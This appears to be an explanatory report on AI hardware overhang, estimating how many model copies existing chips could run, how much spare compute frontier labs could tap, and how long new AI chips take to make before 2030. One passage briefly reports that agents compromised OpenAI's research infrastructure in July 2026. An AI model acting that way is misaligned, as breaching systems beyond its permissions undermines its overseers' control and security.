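# Hardware overhang and the limits on how fast AI research can accelerate before 2030

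## What a hardware overhang is

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that developers could quickly use for more powerful AI once the software exists. Writers on the future of AI have used the idea since about 2010 to argue about how suddenly very capable systems might arrive. If enough chips are already in place when the software is ready, developers can run a great many copies within days, without waiting for factories to make more chips. Otherwise, copies stay scarce and expensive, and their number grows only as fast as people can build machines to run them.

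The old idea of a hardware overhang has some practical importance now that AI systems do part of the work of AI research. Whether the systems available before 2030 could speed up that research more than tenfold depends partly on how much slack today's computers still hold and how long it takes to add more, since even a very fast researcher needs a computer to test an idea. A good deal of AI computing power lies outside the leading labs, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, although the share held by OpenAI and Anthropic is growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between deciding to add capacity and first using it is lengthening, and that researchers may struggle to get machines for their experiments as a result.

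### The vocabulary of compute

Compute means computing power used for AI. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions), and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. AI chips are processors specialised for doing huge numbers of these operations in parallel, and companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would supply the same computing power.

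A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Text goes in and out as tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. In training, chips process an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or the lab's own staff. Experiments are trial runs, mostly much smaller than full training runs, that researchers use to test whether an idea works. All three use the same chips, so more for one leaves less for the others. In autumn 2025 OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that 44% of that went to inference and the rest to training and experiments.

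Software progress is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods, with compute held fixed. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from software progress. If a lab doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, it has six times the effective compute, but counting its chips would reveal only the doubling.

### How the meaning shifted

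The best-known use of "hardware overhang" is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human ability to one far beyond it. Bostrom described the rate of improvement as "optimization power" (the skilled effort going into the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Hardware seemed the easier part to improve, because once the software works, twice the money buys twice the computers. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power for a program that first ran on a personal computer, though expanding one that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more. Bostrom used "hardware overhang" for the extreme case, in which enough computers "to run vast numbers of copies at great speed" already exist when the software is created. He also described a content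 overhang, which is existing material, such as the internet, that a new system could absorb in weeks, and, as a less likely case, an overhang of algorithmic improvements that somebody had already designed.

AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research project, gave the term a tidier definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018). An overhang exists if, when someone develops the software for powerful AI, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems and its owners can divert it from other work. The definition doesn't require the AI to have human-level ability. In the opposite case, the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly and remains rare. Bostrom and AI Impacts are both concerned with running finished systems, so "inference overhang" is a convenient name for their sense of the term.

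After large language models arrived, some researchers began applying the term to an earlier stage, training. This "training overhang" is the gap between the largest training run so far and the largest one that a developer could pay for, house and power at short notice. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog says the older usage, in which overhang means that inference is cheap, has become less common.

The term also has an algorithmic sense, which is older than Bostrom's book. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, describes a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The entry's revision history shows only small changes since October 2012. An "algorithmic overhang" in this sense requires only that such algorithms be possible on existing chips, not that anyone has already developed them.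 Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI could find and use these improvements at an accelerating pace with hardware held constant.

One kind of overhang can exist without the others. Suppose a company trains the first AI able to do the whole of a human researcher's job, and the training occupies every AI chip on Earth for 100 days. There is no training overhang, because nobody can attempt a larger run until factories deliver more chips. But once training ends, the same chips can run an enormous number of copies of the model, so the inference overhang is vast. Whether there is also an algorithmic overhang depends on whether a better method could have done the job with a tenth of the chips, which counting chips can't show. Suppose instead that the company uses 1% of the world's chips, but its system relies on so much search that a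 single copy needs a whole data centre. Then there is room for a training run a hundred times larger, but almost no inference overhang.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

An illustrative calculation gives the number of copies on day 101. Suppose training takes 10²⁷ FLOP, about double the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known run. Spread over 100 days, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with a trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At that rate, the cluster generates about 58 million tokens per second, enough for about 1.2 million copies writing 50 tokens per second each.

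In general:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (training time in seconds × FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data and ten times as much to run, so the number of copies the training cluster can run stays the same. Training on more data raises that number, because the developer needs a bigger cluster to finish on time while each copy takes no more compute to run.

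A cruder method gives the same answer. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), the LessWrong writer devrandom started with the observed speed of one H100 chip, about 2,000 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model. Meta trained such a model on about 24,000 chips, which could together run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each. The two estimates match to the decimal by luck, but estimates of this order of magnitude are common in this literature. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written, in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*, that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute, though that figure assumes large software gains and specialised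 inference chips.

The number of human workers that the 1.2 million copies could match depends on how their output, about 5 trillion tokens a day, is converted into human work. Epoch AI's digital-workers estimate does this in two ways. The first assumes that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make the cluster equal to some 21 million people. The second uses software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed on humans. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work, which would make the same cluster equal to between 600,000 and 6 million people. For OpenAI's actual inference chips in 2025, Epoch AI settled on 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that the AI could do at all. The width of that interval makes any single headcount hard to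 rely on, but even the low end is far above the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted as frontier lab employees.

### Why memory lowers the number

Chips rarely perform arithmetic as fast during inference as they do in training, though the calculation assumes they do. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory before computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At four bits each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them once. Operators reduce the slowdown by serving hundreds of copies together, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every copy.

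However, each copy keeps its own KV cache, a record of the text it has handled so far, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step. The chips must also read this cache for each new token, and it grows with the length of the text. In Epoch AI's basic model, memory speed limits text generation at every batch size, and much of the arithmetic capacity would sit idle if operators didn't use it to read in the next batch of requests.

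Longer inputs greatly reduce output. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the world's stock of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could have produced about 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, which is closer to what an agent handles in a large codebase, the figure drops to 500 million. Part of the drop comes from the extra computation that longer inputs require. A fortyfold drop would cut the illustrative 1.2 million copies to about 30,000, which would still be a large research staff but not an event on the same scale.

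Counts of FLOP can also understate growth. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. Estimating the number of copies from compute alone would have missed more than half of that increase in capacity.

### Why an overhang was thought to make AI's arrival sudden

The argument began with people who thought software was holding AI back. Shulman and Sandberg examined the popular claim that human-level AI would arrive a couple of decades after cheap human-level processing power in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post on their talk, Anders Sandberg pointed out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Rare insights and slow experiments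 may therefore limit the pace of progress, and adding researchers may help little. For example, 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

If so, chips keep improving while the software lags. Bostrom cites a version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. At that rate, after a ten-year delay, a given budget buys about a hundred times the computing power that the first human-level system needs. (At the doubling time of roughly 2.5 years that Epoch AI reports for recent AI chips, the factor is 16.) Whoever finds the missing insight can then run a hundred copies at once, or a faster or larger version, and use them to work on the next improvement.

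Sandberg contrasted this with a world in which hardware is the obstacle. In that world, the first human-level AI needs nearly all of the largest machine anyone can afford, little is left over for a second copy, and initial progress is no faster than growth in the supply of chips. So an early arrival should be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

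Sandberg's gentle early case works if building a system and running it take about the same hardware. Language models take much more hardware to train than to run, as the 1.2 million copies show, so a system can strain the largest existing cluster during training and still come with an enormous inference overhang. The commenter on AI Impacts' blog concluded that a single training run could take the world from a point where nobody has a capability to one where anyone with the model's parameters can run many copies.

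Participants in *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's chapter, raised a good objection to the picture of a sudden jump. They asked why a project would reach human level with such useful and easily obtained resources still unused. A machine that reads very fast would surely have read most of the internet on its way to becoming intelligent, and a project that could gain from more hardware would already have bought it. On this view, overhangs are one-off gains that developers mostly use up along the way. The objectors look right about content, since developers now train language models on internet text from the start. They are also right about hardware for training, but not for inference, because developers can't use up the inference overhang of a model that doesn't exist yet.

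The remaining objection is that the previous model also ran in great numbers. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, a new one improves an existing workforce of millions, which is a much smaller shock than a million researchers suddenly appearing. Readers of devrandom's post also objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that a hundred thousand instances of a mediocre model may not add up to one good one. Others replied that copies have ways to share what any of them learns that no human team has. Copies doing AI research would also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments.

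## How much slack is left in existing compute

Copies of a new model need chips to run on, and most chips are already in use. A developer that wanted more compute without waiting for new machines could rent or buy chips that other companies use, move its own chips from customers to researchers, find chips that stand idle or run badly, or improve its software so that the same chips do more. Renting or reassigning a chip takes it from someone who was using it, whereas using an idle chip does not. Much of the disagreement over whether the slack ran out in 2026 comes from conflating the two.

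### Chips in other companies' hands

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20% and 30% of the AI compute in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimated both the three companies' chips and the world total.

OpenAI's chips are the easiest to count because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix of a few months before, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws once it is in a server. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The biggest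 uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts a 10% chance on this, in which case the total would be just over a million.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the main source is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI counted the Amazon chips at two campuses that appear to serve Anthropic and got between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents many chips from Google and elsewhere, so a total above a million looks reasonable. xAI, now part of SpaceX, mostly uses two data centres in Memphis, called Colossus 1 and 2.

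Epoch AI estimated how much compute was running worldwide at the end of 2025 by taking the total sold by then, about 20 million H100-equivalents, and subtracting those not yet switched on. That leaves 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

The table combines those two totals with the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column gives the most each developer could gain by taking over every other working AI chip in the world.

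| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of working compute | Largest one-off gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11–15% | 7–9 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10–13% | 8–10 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7–10% | 10–13 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6–8% | 12–16 times |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 4–5% | 20–26 times |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 3.55 | 22–30% | 3–5 times |
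| All five | 6.13 | 38–51% | 2–3 times |

The large gains possible for single companies can't all happen at once, because two developers can't both take the same chips. Taking over existing chips could increase the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI at most three- to fivefold. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so even this impossible takeover would equal only 10 to 14 months of growth at that pace.

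Nobody could reach the ceiling in practice, because the chips have other users. Epoch AI found from tracking chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they rent out a good deal of it. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, which an American developer probably couldn't rent. Existing compute is also used for smaller companies' language models, open models that anyone may run, and systems for video, biology and robotics. A large share goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 had recommenders taking about half of Meta's AI compute. A developer that wanted those chips would have to offer more than the chips earn from advertising. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos, and Epoch AI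 thinks the extra revenue could easily run to tens of billions of dollars a year.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab could get more compute more easily, because their parent companies could reassign chips to them. Google had perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so DeepMind's compute could have grown about two and a half times using only Google's chips. However, around half of Google's capacity serves cloud customers, including Anthropic.

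Long contracts also tie up much of the rented capacity, though a developer can sometimes get around them by paying enough. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it reportedly spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But this capacity passed from one frontier developer to another, and the three companies' combined share did not change.

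That share is probably rising anyway. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026 and the world's total to roughly triple. OpenAI forecast that its data centres would reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the two companies start with 20% of world compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. At that rate, their share would be 27% at the end of 2026 and 36% a year later. The largest possible gain would fall from five times to under four and then to under three.

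Spending figures also suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are using a growing share of the world's compute. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's compute was growing 2.6-fold. Some of the extra money went on higher prices, so the two companies' share has probably risen more slowly than their spending.

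### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer can redirect its own chips faster than anyone else's. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development (experiments and training together) and inference. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments and other exploratory work rather than the final training runs that produced released models. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went mostly to research and training. The surge in customer demand during 2026 may well have shifted both companies' compute towards inference.

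Final training runs account for a minority of research spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, as they do at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared the estimated cost of training the two companies' published models with the research spending they disclosed when they prepared to list on the stock market. In theory, companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments of their own and so spend a higher proportion on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai didn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

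These proportions limit how much a developer can gain by reassigning compute. If half of its compute serves customers, cutting them all off doubles the compute for research. If more than half of the research compute already goes to experiments, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, then experiments use more than a quarter of the developer's total compute. Cutting off customers and giving up final training runs would therefore increase the compute for experiments less than fourfold.

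Moving chips from inference to research would cost a developer revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company that turned such customers away would soon have trouble paying for the chips it had freed. It could afford a partial shift, or a short one at a critical moment, more easily than a permanent one. Developers also cannot redirect all the chips that run their models, because cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. For OpenAI, the chips that Microsoft used in this way may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and the figures above do not include them. Some inference already serves developers' own researchers, who now run coding agents throughout the day.

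OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives rare data on how quickly chips move inside a developer. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, fell by 59.2%. The reinforcement learning allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models had about three times Astra's allocation beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%.

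So OpenAI's researchers had enough other work waiting to fill almost all the freed chips within a week. That is good evidence that research compute is flexible and that few of OpenAI's chips are idle, but not much evidence of how valuable the replacement work was. The flexibility also has a limit. The previous month, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a software service that its training runs shared, then restored it with heavy restrictions. This time the restrictions affected the other models too, so compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

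### Idle and badly used chips

"Utilisation" can mean the share of time a chip is busy, or the share of its rated speed it reaches while busy. A chip can be busy all day and still run at a third of its rated speed, so utilisation figures vary widely.

The lowest utilisation estimates come from ordinary companies. *The Overcapacity*, a blog post, cites a survey of 23,000 corporate computing clusters by the software vendor Cast AI, which found that their AI chips had an average utilisation of 5%. If that were typical worldwide, the idle capacity would be enormous. However, Cast AI sells tools for cutting waste, and its survey counts clusters rather than chips, so thousands of small, neglected clusters could produce such an average while holding very little of the world's compute. Frontier developers publish little about their own utilisation, but OpenAI's August data suggest a figure very different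 from 5%.

How much waste to expect from a well-run service depends largely on how many requests it handles at once. In the Kimi K2.6 example, where 72 chips serve a trillion-parameter model, Epoch AI gives a formula for requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out. Before allowing for real-world losses, a rack serving B requests together produces

tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ (0.868 + 0.0005 × B)

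The 0.868 seconds is the time needed to read the model's parameters a thousand times, once per output token, and all the requests share it. Each request adds half a millisecond for reading its own cache. The rack generates about 95,000 tokens per second with 87 requests and about 670,000 with 870. Beyond 870, arithmetic limits the rack's speed, and extra requests don't increase its output. A rack at a tenth of its best load is therefore busy all the time but produces only a seventh of its possible output.

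This kind of waste varies with the time of day, because a developer with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare capacity at night. In 2026 Anthropic reduced its users' quotas during peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times, which it probably would not have done if its chips were equally busy around the clock. Developers could run experiments in the quiet hours, though Anthropic may well do so already.

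Even a full rack falls short of its specifications. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The memory figure also includes time that chips spent passing data to one another. These losses, plus a small delay at every step, cut a rack's expected output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000 in a version of the model that includes further software tricks. Flawless engineering could therefore raise output by at most 60% for this kind of request. Smaller set-ups waste more. Across all the test runs, theoretical speed averaged five times actual speed.

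The last group of idle chips has been sold but never run. At the end of 2025 it amounted to 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used combined. Part of the delay is ordinary installation, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Another part is a shortage of buildings with power and cooling ready. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, quoted by Tunguz, complained of having no such "warm shells" to plug chips into. Faster installation would bring a one-off gain of a quarter to two thirds of the compute then in use, but developers can't use these chips until they have buildings for them.

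### More work from the same chips

Better software can get more output from the same hardware. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the large model's parameters. This roughly triples the speed of text generation for a fixed batch of requests, but it doesn't speed up reading the input, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times. Epoch AI thinks most large providers already use speculative decoding, which would leave little of this gain still available.

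Kimi K2.6 also uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache to reduce memory traffic. The compressed form needs three or four times as much arithmetic in the part of the model that processes earlier text. This is worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

Improvements of this sort, along with smaller models that match older large ones, have made a given level of ability much cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A lab could therefore run far more copies of a model with last year's ability on the chips it has. Researchers usually want the newest model, however, which doesn't get cheaper just because its predecessor did. Cheaper tokens also attract new uses, which take up the freed capacity. Still, this is the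 one form of slack that AI systems could increase through their own research, and nobody knows how large it could become.

Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. The difference mainly reflects hardware rather than another efficiency gain of this kind. As SemiAnalysis describes, the caches of long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory and force operators to move parts of them to slower memory or to disks. A chip with more memory, or faster links to its neighbours, can therefore run more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster. Epoch AI estimated the growth in capacity by combining data on chip sales with its Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and links into account.

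Agent capacity per unit of compute rose to about 1.8 times its level a year before (4.6 divided by 2.6). Since the calculation is based on which chips companies bought, most of that gain presumably came from the new chips, and the owner of an H100 from 2022 got little of it. The gain is therefore not evidence of unused capacity in machines already installed.

### Did the slack run out in 2026?

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman argues that the overhang has largely been used up. Newman uses "overhang" more broadly than Bostrom or AI Impacts, to include all the resources already available when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. There was plenty of digital text to train on, and most office work already took place on computers.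 By Newman's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has since grown a thousandfold. Demand is now large enough "to saturate all available chips – old and new", and less and less other chip production is left to convert.

A direct comparison of supply and demand is inconclusive. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, could generate 6 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi if inputs averaged 25,000 tokens, which is typical of coding agents. That lies between the earlier figures of 20 billion for short inputs and 500 million for very long ones. One estimate put the total that providers were processing, including inputs, at 5 billion tokens per second, so these chips could have handled all the demand at that time unless inputs were very long.

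Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or the most generously funded engineers at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so any surplus would shrink by a factor of about three each year. With the high demand figure and medium-length inputs, the surplus would last four or five months. With the low figure and short inputs, it would last more than four years. With the high figure and the longest inputs, demand would already be eight times supply. Epoch AI didn't know how large the models generating these tokens were, and small models need far fewer chips per token.

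Rental prices are better evidence of slack. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Even the H100, a four-year-old design whose rental price had been falling, became more expensive to rent. If cloud companies had owned large numbers of idle chips, they would have competed for customers and pushed prices down.

Developers also began to ration compute. When Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits, it also stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant rose to four million a week. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked compute, according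 to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reports that several frontier labs said they feared they had bought too little compute, though only a few months earlier the common worry had been that they were buying too much.

Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, calls the compute shortage temporary, because a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending is on the way and the sudden demand came from essentially one use, software development. Intel's chief executive, however, saw no relief before 2028. Even if Evans is right about the cause, AI researchers would feel the shortage, because AI research consists of the same kind of work.

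The shortage shows that few good chips were idle, but chips in use could still be reassigned. Several events cited as signs of scarcity were reassignments. OpenAI gave up a video product while its coding assistant was booming, Anthropic took over a rival's data centre, and OpenAI's researchers moved their chips from one model to others within a week. High prices normally move chips from less valuable uses to more valuable ones, and a higher bidder can still take compute from the recommender systems, cloud customers and smaller developers that used most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

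A single developer has a useful but modest amount of slack left. Based on figures for the end of 2025, if Anthropic had cut off all its customers and also made a compute deal the size of Colossus 1, its research compute would have grown less than 2.5-fold. If that compute was already growing fourfold a year, it would have reached the same level in about eight months anyway.

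## How long it takes to make more AI chips

Once a developer has used up the spare capacity in existing compute, it needs new chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips, using designs from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. A customer that orders an existing design waits roughly six to nine months for a working server if TSMC has room on its production lines. In late 2026 it has very little, so most extra output depends on new capacity, which takes one to five years to build.

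### From order to server

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A factory, or fab, builds up the circuits in dozens of layers. For each layer, a lithography machine prints a pattern on the wafer (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Other machines then etch, coat and clean the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Most current AI chips use the 5- and 3-nanometre generations.

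Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that holds a model's parameters and caches. They stack thin memory chips and wire them together vertically, so data moves much faster than in ordinary memory. HBM takes longer to make than the processor, so it must be ordered early. Some stacks also depend on the same factories as the processor, because TSMC makes their bottom layer on its 3-nanometre lines.

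Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin base with very dense wiring. Once the packages have been tested, server makers mount them on boards with power supplies, cooling and network links. Cheap parts can cause delays here too. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that power-management chips were in short supply, although factories make them with decades-old processes.

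| Step | Rough duration | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 3–5 months | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 6 months, alongside the wafers | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor |
| Testing | Days to weeks | TSMC, ASE, KYEC |
| Server assembly and delivery | Several weeks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron |

These durations are industry rules of thumb and exclude time spent queueing. They fit reasonably well with Epoch AI's September 2025 analysis of lead times, in which buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Installing them in a data centre then adds a few weeks to three months.

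### The tightest step in late 2026

Wei's quarterly answers to analysts show how the shortage developed. In January, he said in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud companies had told him they started arranging their electricity supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. By July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he described packaging capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also welcomed a competing packaging technology from Intel, because customers who could package their chips elsewhere would buy more wafers from TSMC. Companies rarely welcome a rival, so this is good evidence that packaging was limiting sales.

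Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that wafers made on TSMC's two newest processes were in short supply, as was its packaging. Packaging was probably the tightest constraint in 2026, followed closely by 3-nanometre wafers.

Wafers will probably become the main limit, since packaging capacity can grow faster. TSMC should be able to package about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, according to a summary of a Taiwanese news report (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026). Industry talk puts capacity at 200,000 or more a month in 2027, which would be a rise of more than 50% in a year (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026). TSMC has not confirmed these figures. Outside packaging firms are also expanding (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp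 expansion*, 2026).

The evidence that memory is scarce is less direct. In July, Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was about 68%. Memory makers usually earn margins like that only when buyers are competing for scarce supply. They also need clean rooms and tools, so they can't respond to high prices much faster than TSMC can. Memory could limit the number of finished AI chips even if TSMC solved its own supply problems.

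Suppliers don't expect the shortage to end soon. TSMC told investors in October that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. On the same call, Wei said customers kept raising their forecasts, and he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. In July, he had expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip before then.

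ASML expects that its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet demand, and it is looking for ways to expand further, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the existing plan as a 30% increase in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028, which together would raise ASML's annual capacity by about 70%. Chipmakers are already trying to order machines from its 2029 and 2030 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*.

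### Switching existing lines to AI chips

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to make fewer other chips, because TSMC has almost no idle production lines. Its factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and sharing equipment between process generations.

TSMC's accounts suggest that its existing factories could still increase output substantially. Its 3-nanometre process brought in 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and 33% in the third, according to a Chinese transcript of the October call (张, *台积电法说会*). Total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period. If wafers made up a constant share of that total, 3-nanometre wafer revenue grew by about 70% in two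 quarters, before any of TSMC's planned new 3-nanometre factories had opened. Price rises may explain part of the increase, and some of the 5-nanometre tools that TSMC converted to 3-nanometre production had probably been making AI chips already.

TSMC has less room left to shift production to AI chips. Smartphone chips made up 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, and the category that includes AI chips made up 68%. If TSMC stopped making phone chips and the freed lines earned the same revenue from AI, that category would grow by about 31%. To do this, TSMC would have to abandon Apple, one of its two most important customers.

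Most reallocation is therefore likely to be partial, and some of it only moves capacity between AI companies. In September, for example, Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit was getting more 3-nanometre capacity. Chip designs are also tied to a particular manufacturing process, so a line that makes phone chips can't start making AI processors unless somebody has a design ready for that process. Moving a design to another manufacturer takes years of joint work with that manufacturer.

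### Adding tools to existing factories

Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the chipmaker then needs time to install them and raise the line's yield, the share of chips that work.

TSMC's second factory in Arizona supports that estimate. In January 2026 the building was complete and TSMC planned to bring in tools that year. By October, TSMC was aiming for volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its earlier schedule. That target is at least 18 months after January 2026, even though the building was already finished and the tools had presumably been ordered well in advance.

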